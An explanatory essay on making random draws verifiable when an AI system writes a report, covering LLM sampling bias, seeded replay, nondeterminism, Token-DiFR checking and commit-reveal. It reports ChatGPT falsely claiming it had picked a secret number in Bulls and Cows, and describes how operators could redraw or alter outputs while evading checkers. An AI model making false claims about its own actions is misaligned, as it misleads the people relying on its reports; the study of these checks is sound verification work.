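A seed that the sender picks and seals has the opposite weakness, because the receiver can't see it in advance but the sender chose it. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) reports a scheme by the computer scientist Ed Felten that deals with both problems for random searches at airports. Under the scheme, the US airport security agency picks and seals a random value each morning, and officials then roll dice in public to produce a second value. The day's seed is the sum of the two, so the agency doesn't choose it, and travelers can't work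 it out before the agency opens the seal at the end of the day. A beacon number published after the sealing can replace the dice. Either way, the sender must be unable to change the sealed value or refuse to open it.

Counting reports over time does not restrict the individual seed, so it can miss a sender who changes messages without changing how often each one appears. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2021) analyzes this kind of tampering. The table compares the main methods on the four things a checker has to establish. None of the methods can establish the true state without outside evidence.

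| Method | Function | Seed | State | Only one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a seeded run | Yes, if the checker has the same model and settings | Confirms that the seed gives the message, but not who chose it | Takes the case file as given | No |
| Commit-reveal (sealing the seed in advance) | Yes, if the checker can recompute the message after opening | Prevents later changes and keeps it hidden, but the sender may have chosen it | Can fix the file, but not show that it is true | Only if the record allows one seal per case |
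| Public randomness beacon | No | Puts it beyond the sender's control, but everyone can see it | No | Only if the sender must name the beacon round in advance |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Can show that the message fits a sealed seed without opening it | Can show that the message fits a sealed file, but not that the file is true | Not by itself |
| Hiding the outcome from the sender | Yes, if the protocol runs the agreed function | Keeps the sender from seeing or steering the draw | Needs an auditor | Removes the motive, since the sender can't tell a good draw from a bad one |
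| Counting reports over time | Only on average | No | Only if the truth comes out later | Only if redrawing shifts the frequencies |

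## Whether a language model can make a random draw or keep one hidden

The simplest way to run the prosecutor's rule on a language model would be to instruct the model to say "guilty" with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Nobody would have to supply or seal a random seed. Whether this works depends on two pieces of software that are easy to confuse.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate program called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. The sampler uses a pseudorandom generator, so it can draw with whatever odds the model sets. If the model gave "guilty" a probability of 3/7 whenever the file showed an innocent defendant, the sampler would randomize the report as the prosecutor promised.

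Models often give outcomes the wrong probabilities. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. It gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and got A all 200 times. When they swapped the probabilities, the answer switched to B, so the instruction affected only which single answer came out. GPT-4o correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution instead of drawing from it.

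Operators can flatten a model's probabilities by raising a setting called temperature, but not by nearly enough. For some of the distributions that Jang and colleagues requested, the model's favorite token was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. They calculate that turning such a gap into 70/30 odds would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2. The prosecutor's 3/7 is closer to even odds, so it would take about 49. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, got unreadable output from GPT-4o on some tasks at a temperature of 1.2.

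### How far off the odds are

In a much broader experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked 11 models for 1,000 samples from each of 15 probability distributions, ranging from a weighted coin to distributions that produce extreme outliers. A model passed on a distribution if a standard statistical test did not distinguish its samples from genuine ones.

When a model wrote all 1,000 samples in one reply, the median pass rate was 7%, or one distribution out of 15. GPT-4o did best, passing six. When each sample came from a separate request, ten of the eleven models failed all 15. Llama 4 Scout passed one, a coin that should give 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. That coin is the test's closest match to the prosecutor's. Seven of the other ten models missed its probability by about 0.3, the same error a model would make by answering 1 every time.

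The paper attributes the difference to self-correction. A model that can see its earlier numbers can balance them, which it can't do across separate requests. A court would be in the worse situation, that of separate requests, because the system reads one file and writes one report. Balancing gives the right frequencies, but it doesn't make the draws independent. After a run of 1s, a 0 becomes more likely, so someone reading along can start to predict the next answer.

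The bias persists when the random choice is a small part of a larger writing task, as it would be in a report. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write medical multiple-choice questions and place the correct answer at random among four positions. GPT-OSS-120B put it in position C 54.6% of the time and in position A 4.5% of the time.

The odds also change with the language of the instruction. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to toss a fair coin 50 times in each of four languages. GPT-5.1 split 84% to 16% in English and 54% to 46% in Chinese, and gave the same side at least 96% of the time in French and Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French. An operator who knew of such a pattern could change the conviction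 rate by translating the instructions, without changing a word of the announced rule.

Even a small error can lose the prosecutor every conviction, because his best rule leaves the judge exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she could count on the error staying below five percentage points, he could again leave a margin by aiming five points lower, and still expect 56.5 convictions per 100 defendants. But such a limit is hard to promise when the odds depend on the wording and language of the prompt.

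Better models alone may not fix this. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, models that people rated as more capable tended to be less random. Jang and colleagues tested one open model, OLMo-2, at successive stages of its training. The average gap between requested and actual probabilities was 0.24 after the initial training on text, and it rose to 0.44 over the later stages, increasing at each one, as the developers taught the model to follow instructions and solve problems. One plausible reason is that this later training rewards the single best answer, and a model that always gives that answer can't vary it. The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, and Zheng and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning, so current systems may do better.

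Training can also target the problem directly. Arabi and colleagues sampled many answers to the same prompt and gave higher rewards to answers that had come up too rarely than to those that had come up too often. This removed 79% of the error on most of the distributions used in training, but only 36% on types of distribution that the model had not seen. The coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time landed heads 67.8% of the time before this training and 4.1% after it, which is still about eight times the correct rate.

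### Borrowing a fair coin

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) got better draws from a language model without retraining it. They adapted rejection sampling, a statistical method that turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. An ordinary program flips a fair coin, and the language model accepts or rejects the result. If the result is rejected, the program flips again.

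To get the prosecutor's odds for an innocent defendant, the model should accept every "innocent" result and three quarters of the "guilty" ones. Out of 80 flips, it keeps all 40 "innocent" results and 30 of the 40 "guilty" ones, so "guilty" makes up 30/70, or 3/7, of the results it keeps.

In tests of four models on coins with 101 different weights, Llama 3.1 missed the requested probability by an average of about 20 percentage points with direct requests and about 6 with rejection sampling. In most tests of the other models, rejection sampling also cut the error by more than half.

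This is surprising because accepting three quarters of the "guilty" results is itself a weighted coin flip, which models do badly. The method helps because the program's fair coin provides some of the randomness, and the model has to randomize only when the proposed result is "guilty". In the prosecutor's case, if the model accepts 85% of the "guilty" results instead of 75%, the final probability of "guilty" is 0.46 instead of 0.43, so an error of ten percentage points shrinks to three.

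Xiao and colleagues also removed the outside coin by always proposing the same result. Llama's average error was then about 12 points, so the new prompt accounted for part of the gain. Some of the prompt's benefit seems to have come from a mistake. The model often got the formula for the acceptance probability wrong, and when the researchers told it how to calculate the probability correctly, the error rose to 18 points.

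The prosecutor would still have trouble, because Llama's acceptance decisions were noticeably biased for target probabilities between 0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes 3/7. Even the three-point error in the example is too large for him. An operator whose program flips fair coins can also have it flip a 3/7 coin and leave the model out of the draw.

### Seeds that a model makes up

Having the model invent a seed and then apply the rule to it only replaces one random choice with another, and models pick some numbers much more often than others. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

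Suppose the prosecutor's rule uses a number from 1 to 100 and gives an innocent defendant "guilty" if the number is 42 or lower, the highest cutoff that keeps the chance at or below 3/7. Both favorites then lead to "guilty". Picks of 42 alone would give at least 78% of innocent defendants that message, and a judge who knew this would convict nobody. If the rule instead uses a number from 1 to 10, with "guilty" for 1 to 4, almost every innocent defendant would get "innocent", because GPT-4o picked 7 in 97% of calls. Both rules look fair, and with uniform draws they would give innocent defendants "guilty" at nearly the same rate, 42% and 40%.

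Longer seeds help less than expected. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports systematic biases in the characters of "random" strings that models write. It proposes having the model write two strings and using the comparison between them as the source of randomness. This may bring the draw closer to the intended probabilities, but the sender's own system still produces the strings, and an operator who dislikes them can run it again.

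### A number nobody wrote down

Even if a model could draw a good seed, it would have to keep the seed from the judge until she gives her verdict. The model might say that it has picked a number and will reveal it afterwards, but in an ordinary chat it may have nowhere to keep that number.

At every turn, the system feeds the conversation back into the model, which computes its next reply from that text. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, consider where else a number might be stored. The model's weights are fixed in training, so they are the same for all users and don't change during a chat. The hardware also stores intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation, but anyone with the same model could recompute these from the text. If the model "decides" on a number without writing it as tokens, no record of the decision remains.

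Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn this into an impossibility proof. They consider a chat agent whose replies depend only on the visible conversation and fresh randomness. The agent is supposed to hold a secret, such as the word in a game of Hangman, and answer questions about it by a fixed rule.

To apply the proof to a seed, suppose the conversation so far is compatible with two seeds, 0.2 and 0.8, and the judge asks whether the seed is below one half. The correct answer is yes for 0.2 and no for 0.8, so the agent would have to say yes with probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. It can't, because the visible text is the same in both cases, and so its probability of saying yes is also the same. Answering at random doesn't help, because each seed has only one correct answer. An agent of this kind is therefore bound by a seed only if it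 writes the seed into the conversation, where the judge can read it.

The argument does not apply to a model that always picks the same number, such as 42. The model can answer every question consistently because the same text leads it to 42 each time. But the number was never a random draw, and a judge with access to the same model can discover it by asking for a number in a new chat.

Baldelli and colleagues tested models on Hangman and on a diagnosis exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The candidates included the revealed secret, and all of them fitted the game so far. A model passed if it said yes only to the secret it had revealed. Four open models without private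 memory passed in 2 to 26% of runs. Adding commercial-style memory tools, which store facts from past conversation, mostly made little difference.

Private notes that the model could update each turn worked much better. The best version passed every Hangman run with the largest Qwen3 model, but a smaller Qwen3 model never scored above 20% in the patient exercise with such notes. Some newer systems keep the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn, which also works in principle. This takes about ten times as much text as the notes, and it helps only if the model writes the number in that reasoning.

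Private notes make a hidden draw possible, but the judge can't check it. She can't see the notes, and the operator who stores them can read or replace them.

### Games against a host with no number

Kocakir and Ugurdag tested a consumer product with the game Bulls and Cows. The host picks a secret five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. There are only 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can list the ones that still fit after each answer.

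In five games played in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice on November 26, 2026, ChatGPT said each time that it had picked a number. Its answers contradicted each other in all five games, first on turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6 respectively. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the experimenter's program guessed 73685, ChatGPT said that only two digits were in the right place.

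At the end of each game, the program gave up and asked for the number. In four of the five games ChatGPT named one, and each number contradicted at least four of its earlier answers. In the other game it said it had forgotten. The sample is small and comes from one account, but the transcripts are public and the contradictions don't depend on anyone's judgment. Before the first contradiction, the answers narrowed down the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would, so a player would have had no reason to be suspicious.

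Contradictory answers can reveal that a host has no fixed number. In the paper's simulations, a host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself by turn 5 in 79% of games, and one that took them into account on 95% of turns had done so in 12%. But a host can avoid contradicting itself without ever having chosen a number.

Such a host waits for a guess, picks one of the remaining possible numbers at random, and answers as if that were the secret. On the next turn it picks again from the numbers that still fit. If the first guess is 12345, the correct answer for 47% of the possible numbers is that no digits are in the right place and either two or three are in the wrong place. An honest host, whose number is equally likely to be any of them, therefore gives one of these answers 47% of the time. The late-deciding host does too, because it picks at random from the same list. After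 the same answer, both hosts have the same list of remaining numbers, each equally likely, so the same reasoning applies on the next turn. Every possible game is therefore exactly as likely with one host as with the other. In 300 simulated games with each host, the player needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either one.

An adversarial host uses the same freedom to always give the answer that leaves the most possible numbers. The player then needs an average of 8.37 guesses, 41% more. This host never contradicts itself either, so a player who checks every answer at the end will find that they all fit the number the host reveals.

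A prosecutor who names his seed only after the verdict can report everyone as "guilty" and then name a suitable seed for each innocent defendant, whether or not he ever drew one. The judge would lose nothing if he drew the seed late but honestly, but she can't tell from one case whether he did. Kocakir and Ugurdag therefore propose having a server outside the model draw and seal the number before the first guess.

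### When a model says "I flipped a coin"

A model that says it flipped a coin may be right in a narrow sense, since the sampler does use random numbers to choose tokens. But the statement doesn't reveal the odds, and the model can say the same thing after choosing one answer with near certainty. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined answers that models described with words like "random", "coin flip" or "guess" when comparing two options in tests of social bias. True coin flips would have given a measured share of about 50%. Across 12 models and five datasets, the share fell between 45 and 55% in only 8 of 60 combinations. Many of those models are small or old, but the results give a judge little reason to treat such a description as evidence of a fair flip.

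Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that an assistant that claims to have picked a number when none exists is making a false statement about itself, even if unintentionally. An operator may also mistakenly believe that the system follows the 3/7 rule because the rule is in its instructions.

The simplest remedy is to let another program make the draw. The model reads the case file and reports the state, a random-number generator supplies the seed, and ordinary code applies the function f and writes the message. The model then doesn't need to produce odds of 3/7 or see the seed. For rules with more complicated odds, an operator can have the model write down the probabilities and the program draw from them. In Jang and colleagues' tests with simple distributions, the written probabilities were off by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.52 for the model's own draws.

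Even if a model could draw with perfect odds, a judge would have only its word that it drew once and kept the result. Some researchers would still see using an outside generator as giving up. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* argues that a model that needs one for a simple random number has "merely memorized the vocabulary of probability", which is a reasonable complaint about what the model can do.

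An outside generator produces a number that someone can record, seal or supply from elsewhere, but it doesn't by itself prevent an operator from drawing again. The model's sampler also uses a seed, so an operator who would rather let the model write the message can record that seed and let others replay the run.

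## Seeded sampling that can be replayed

Anyone who has the sampler's seed and the model's probabilities can work out which token the sampler had to pick. If an AI system writes the prosecutor's report, the function f consists of the model and its sampler, and a checker can replay the run to see whether it gives the same word.

### From a seed to a word

The model gives each possible token a raw score, or logit. To get probabilities, the software divides each logit by the temperature, raises e to the result, and divides by the total over all tokens. Suppose that for an innocent defendant the model gives "guilty" a logit of 1.099 and "innocent" a logit of 1.386. Raising e to these powers gives 3 and 4, so at temperature 1 the probabilities are 3/7 and 4/7. (Most models would need retraining to get the odds this close.)

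*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) describes inverse-transform sampling as the most common way to draw from such probabilities. This is the painted strip again, with "guilty" covering the stretch from 0 to 3/7 and "innocent" covering the rest. The seed supplies one number u between 0 and 1. The sampler writes "guilty" if u is 0.35, for example, and "innocent" if u is 0.60.

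Most software for running language models uses the Gumbel-max rule instead, because it is faster on graphics processors (GPUs), as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out. The seed supplies a separate number u for every token. The sampler turns each u into noise with the formula −ln(−ln u), multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the largest total. Here is one draw at temperature 1:

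| | "guilty" | "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.099 | 1.386 |
| u from the seed | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Noise, −ln(−ln u) | 1.031 | 0.087 |
| Total | 2.13 | 1.47 |

The sampler writes "guilty". If another seed gave the same two numbers in reverse order, the totals would be 1.19 and 2.42, and the sampler would write "innocent".

The rule gives the right odds because the difference between two such noise terms exceeds any gap d with probability 1/(1 + e^d). The score for "guilty" is lower by 0.288, the natural logarithm of 4/3, so "guilty" is chosen with probability 1/(1 + 4/3), or 3/7. At temperature 0 there is no noise, so every innocent defendant gets "innocent".

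Each case needs its own seed. The example code in vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for a popular program that runs language models, sets the seed to 42. If an operator copied that setting into every request, every one-word report would have the same noise, and all the innocent defendants would get the same word, except any whose files produced different logits.

A replay also lets the checker recompute the logits and see whether the model really gave "guilty" a probability of 3/7 or something closer to 90%. The checker can also test the other half of the rule, which requires the system to write "guilty" for a guilty defendant whatever the seed. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a way to store the noise from one run and reuse it with a different input, and uses it to create alternative versions of student writing. A checker could use the same method to replace the innocent defendant's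 file with a guilty defendant's and confirm that the system writes "guilty".

### Why the same seed can give a different word

A replay gives the same word only if the checker's logits are the same as the sender's, or very close. Matching them is hard because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. With three digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model computes its logits from an enormous number of such sums.

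In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained that the order in which a GPU adds numbers changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, split up their sums differently for small and large batches to keep the processor busy. As a result, the last digits of the numbers computed for one person's answer depend on how many other people are using the server. Engineers had often blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time, but the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

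To measure the effect, the lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where chance should play no part. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The lab then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the usual kernels and 55 seconds with the new ones, which fell to 42 seconds after the lab improved one of the new kernels.

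*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of GPUs, like batch size, change answers, especially in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought. This can happen when a system reasons about the case file before writing a one-word report, but not when it writes only the word.

### Deterministic modes in late 2026

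vLLM and its main open-source rival, SGLang, now both offer modes meant to give the same output regardless of other traffic. vLLM labels its mode as beta and lists the models it has tested, including several from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both modes by comparing complete sets of logits bit by bit. One test, which closely resembles a replay, compared the logits from writing an answer one token at a time, as a server does, with those from feeding the whole answer to the model at once. A checker who already has the answer can use the second method, which is several times faster. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic setups gave identical logits both ways in all 384 comparisons, but the fourth, a version of SGLang's, did so in only 3. With Gemma 3 4B, the best setup matched in 192 of 384 comparisons and the others in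 5 or fewer. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list, and a difference in the last bits rarely changes a word. Still, an operator can't assume that switching on a deterministic mode makes reports exactly replayable.

The modes are also slow. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this was why companies mostly kept such modes for debugging. By November, at least one research system had a much smaller slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, and its own system at 1.04 to 1.17 times. That system keeps most of the fast kernels but stops the server from choosing among them based on the batch.

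Xin and colleagues also tested replay with seeds. For each of three models, their system reproduced all 512 seeded answers bit for bit under different server loads. In SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

Detent is exact, but its outputs are identical only for the same model, hardware and settings, so a checker with different GPUs could get a different word than an honest sender did.

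### Scoring a near match

Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that tolerates small numerical differences. Their method, Token-DiFR, asks how far each token was from winning the draw. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer to a trusted copy of the model, gets the logits at every position, and adds the noise from the agreed seed. The score for a token is

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*]),

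where t* is the token the sender reported, t̂ is the token that wins in the checker's calculation, ℓ is a logit, g is the noise and T is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, the score is 0. If the seed in the table above leads to "guilty" and the sender reports "innocent", the score is 2.13 − 1.47, or 0.66. The checker caps very large scores, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with what honest runs produce.

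The experiments ran three models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 2,000 prompts and generated up to 512 tokens per answer. The honest runs varied the software and the type and number of GPUs. Each faulty run had one error, such as the wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer digits to save money.

In most honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With the wrong seed, 76 to 85% still matched, because in ordinary text the next token is often nearly certain whatever the seed. A single matching token is weak evidence that the sender used the right seed, so the checker needs to compare many tokens.

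The table shows how detection improved with the number of tokens for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model on which detection was hardest of the three. Each figure is the chance that a faulty batch of tokens scores worse than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Model stored in 4 bits | Working memory stored in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
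| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Across the models, a wrong seed could be detected within 100 to 500 tokens, and 4-bit quantization within about 300. The small temperature change was hard to detect on this model because honest runs on different GPUs already differed. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the sender, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

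The temperature matters to the prosecutor because an innocent defendant's chance of "guilty" is already at the limit of 3/7, or 42.9%. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 increases that chance to 43.5%. A dishonest operator would have little reason to do this, since it brings only about half an extra conviction per 100 defendants from a trusting judge, but an honest operator who sets the temperature wrong could lose all 60 convictions.

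### Tests that work without the seed

Most companies don't let customers see or set the seed, and much of the research on checking AI services therefore does without it. One simple test measures how unlikely the tokens in the answers are, on average, under a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that this test needs about five to ten times as much text as Token-DiFR to catch some faults, including quantization. An operator can also evade it easily by adjusting the temperature to cancel quantization's effect on the average. When the researchers did this, the test did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model because changing the temperature doesn't make the individual tokens agree with the seed.

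Other tests compare the overall distribution of answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a company that secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. A test for this has to ignore differences in temperature, system prompts and other configuration, because honest companies vary in these too. After the researchers adjusted two earlier tests to ignore such differences, neither caught the substitution with 200 requests. API-TAIL first estimates a single temperature for all the answers, then counts those that still look strange for the advertised model. It caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested, but almost never in one of the others.

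A model's biases when choosing at random can help identify it. Models have different favorite numbers, for example, so *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the distribution of one-token answers as a fingerprint. *KBF* (2026), which asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, found that 7 of 28 unofficial resellers gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised.

These tests check only the model's identity, which isn't enough for the judge. An operator who redraws with the advertised model would pass, because every word still comes from that model. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, including their own version, which can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. An operator could type any text, run it through the right model and record a perfect fingerprint. The fingerprint would prove that the model had processed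 the text, but not that the sampler had chosen it.

### When everything depends on one word

Karvonen and colleagues pool their scores because a single token usually carries too little information. Pooling works for a customer checking whether a company is running the advertised model, but the judge needs to know whether one particular word is right.

Suppose the system writes a 500-token report on an innocent defendant. At the decisive word, the totals are 1.19 for "guilty" and 2.42 for "innocent", but the operator changes the word to "guilty" and lets the model continue from there. The changed word scores 1.23, which raises the average over the report by about 0.0025. In the tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the scores of honest tokens had a standard deviation of 0.04, so the average over 500 of them would vary by about 0.002 even without tampering. A threshold low enough to catch the change would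 also flag some honest reports.

The checker should therefore look at the decisive word by itself. In the honest Llama runs, only about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.15, so a score of 1.23 would be strong evidence of tampering. The same score is weaker evidence with Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the honest sender used a different type of GPU from the checker, one token in 1,000 scored above 4, and with different software one in 100 scored above 2.2. These figures come from ordinary chat, where most tokens are nearly certain, so honest disagreements should be more common for a word with odds close to even.

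Rounding differences between machines can change the result of a draw when the seed is close to the model's probability. With inverse-transform sampling, a seed of 0.430 gives "innocent" if the model's probability of "guilty" is 0.4286, but "guilty" if another machine rounds that probability to 0.431. Either word could be honest, so the checker has to allow some tolerance, and a prosecutor who knows this can report whichever word favors him in every close draw.

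Suppose the checker accepts any word whose total is within 0.05 of the winner's. If the prosecutor always chooses "guilty" in such cases, the share of innocent defendants he reports as guilty rises from 42.9% (3/7) to 44.1%. That adds less than one conviction per 100 defendants, but a judge who suspects it will acquit everyone. The prosecutor can prevent this by announcing a rate of 41.6% instead. Choosing "guilty" in every close draw would then bring the share only up to 3/7, and drawing honestly would still give him 59 convictions per 100 defendants.

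Having ordinary code make the draw, which is the remedy for models that get the odds wrong, also removes most of this uncertainty. If the code compares a whole-number seed with a fixed cutoff, the draw gives the same result on every computer. Rounding can then matter only when the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to different readings of the file.

The checker can and should replay every case, since one word takes only one pass through the model. Karvonen and colleagues recommend random spot checks, which work well for faults that affect all of a company's output. But if the prosecutor changes five of 100 reports and the checker replays ten at random, the chance of catching at least one changed report is only 42%.

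### Weights, prompt and seed

A checker needs the model's weights to replay a run. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but only the company, or an auditor it trusts, can check a closed model's runs. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let others check a run without the weights, but they take a lot of computation.

The checker also needs the exact prompt, including any instructions the operator adds. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using temperature 0, which needs no seed. Two scored about as their advertised settings would predict, and three diverged more. Two of those three turned out to be using an older conversation format with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. Without the exact prompt, a checker could mistake a formatting difference for cheating. Testing at temperature 0 also wouldn't help the judge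 much, because an operator can behave well at that setting and cheat at others.

The prompt must be recorded before the operator knows the seed. The sampler uses new noise for each token, so the result can depend on the decisive word's position in the report. If the sampler doesn't pick "guilty" in a one-word report, an operator who knows the seed can ask for a full sentence instead and see whether the sampler picks "guilty" as the fifth word.

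A checker who has the weights, prompt and seed can confirm that the seed produces the reported word. But the operator may have drawn new seeds until an innocent defendant got "guilty", which takes 2.3 tries on average. The final run replays exactly, with a score of 0, and contains no trace of the discarded runs.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend that companies let customers set the seed for each request, which would take the choice away from the operator. But a judge who sets the seed also knows it before she rules, so the prosecutor would lose most of his convictions. If the operator chooses the seed instead, the operator must at least seal it before seeing the case file.

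## Commit-reveal: sealing the seed before the facts are known

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to flip a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice flips a coin he can't see, she can tell him he lost no matter how it landed. The judge has the same problem with the prosecutor's draw.

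In Blum's simplest solution, Alice picks a large whole number, scrambles it with a function that nobody can reverse, and reads the result to Bob. He guesses whether her number is odd or even, and his guess serves as the coin flip. She then tells him the number, and he scrambles it himself to check that she hasn't switched numbers.

Blum worried that every function might reveal whether the number it hid was odd or even, so he also gave a version based on squares. Bob multiplies two secret primes and gives Alice the product, say 21. She picks a number, squares it, divides by 21 and sends him the remainder. If the remainder is 4, her number could be 2, 5, 16 or 19. A quick calculation sorts these into two types, 2 and 19 or 5 and 16, and Bob guesses which type she picked. He can't do better than chance, because both types give the same remainder. To switch types, Alice would have to find a number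 of the other type that also gives 4, which would reveal Bob's primes, since 5 − 2 = 3 is a factor of 21. Blum used a 160-digit product, which he assumed nobody could factor within five years on 1,000 of the best computers of the day.

After the flip, Alice knows the result, but Bob doesn't until she decides to prove it to him. Blum recommended the method for cases in which one side needs a secret random number but would rather choose it, as is the case with the prosecutor's seed.

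### A sealed seed for the prosecutor

The seed is a whole number from 0 to 6. A guilty defendant always gets "guilty", and an innocent one gets "guilty" only if the seed is 0, 1 or 2, which happens with probability exactly 3/7. Once this rule is on record, the procedure is as follows.

1. Before reading the case file, the prosecutor draws a secret number from 0 to 6, say 5, and a long random salt. He publishes the hash of the two together, along with the case number.
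2. The judge draws a number of her own, say 4, and sends it to him.
3. He adds the numbers, divides by 7 and keeps the remainder. Here 5 + 4 = 9, so the seed is 2.
4. He reads the file, applies the rule and sends the message.
5. The judge gives her verdict.
6. When she can no longer change it, he reveals the 5 and the salt. She hashes them, compares the result with the published hash, adds her 4, and checks that the seed and the facts of the case lead to the word she received.

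The seal stops the prosecutor from changing his number after he hears hers. Without it, he could answer her 4 with a 3 and get a seed of 0. The seal also protects him, because if she knew his number, she could always choose hers so that the seed was 3 or more. Every report would then be true, and he would get only 30 convictions.

The seed is random as long as either the prosecutor or the judge draws at random without knowing the other's number. For any number the judge sends, each of the seven numbers the prosecutor might have sealed gives a different seed, and the reverse is also true. Neither therefore has to trust the other to draw at random. An operator who lets a language model pick the sealed number loses this protection, because a judge who knows which number the model picks most often can choose hers to steer the seed.

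Several people can contribute to the seed. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) describes a protocol in which several servers each seal a number, then open the seals and add the numbers up. One honest server is enough to make the total random. The servers open their seals in reverse order, so a server that copied another's seal would have to open the copy before learning the number inside. In the courtroom, a defense lawyer could also add a number, but the prosecutor's number must stay sealed until after the verdict, or the judge would know the seed.

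The salt keeps the judge from finding the number by hashing all seven possibilities. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try. The prosecutor needs a new salt for each case, because once he opens a seal, the judge could use its salt to find the number in any other seal made with it. The number and the salt should also have fixed lengths. Otherwise, if seeds can have more than one digit, a prosecutor who hashed the digits 1234… could open the seal as the number 1 with the salt 234… or as 12 with the salt 34….

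Commit-reveal depends on the hash function remaining secure. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without saying which algorithms they affect. An operator who needs seals to last for years should be prepared to change algorithms.

### Why a sealed seed need not be random

If the judge sends no number and the prosecutor's sealed number is itself the seed, the prosecutor can seal a 0 every time. Every seal opens correctly and every report follows the rule, yet all 100 defendants get "guilty". He doesn't need to know who is innocent when he seals, because guilty defendants get "guilty" whatever the seed is.

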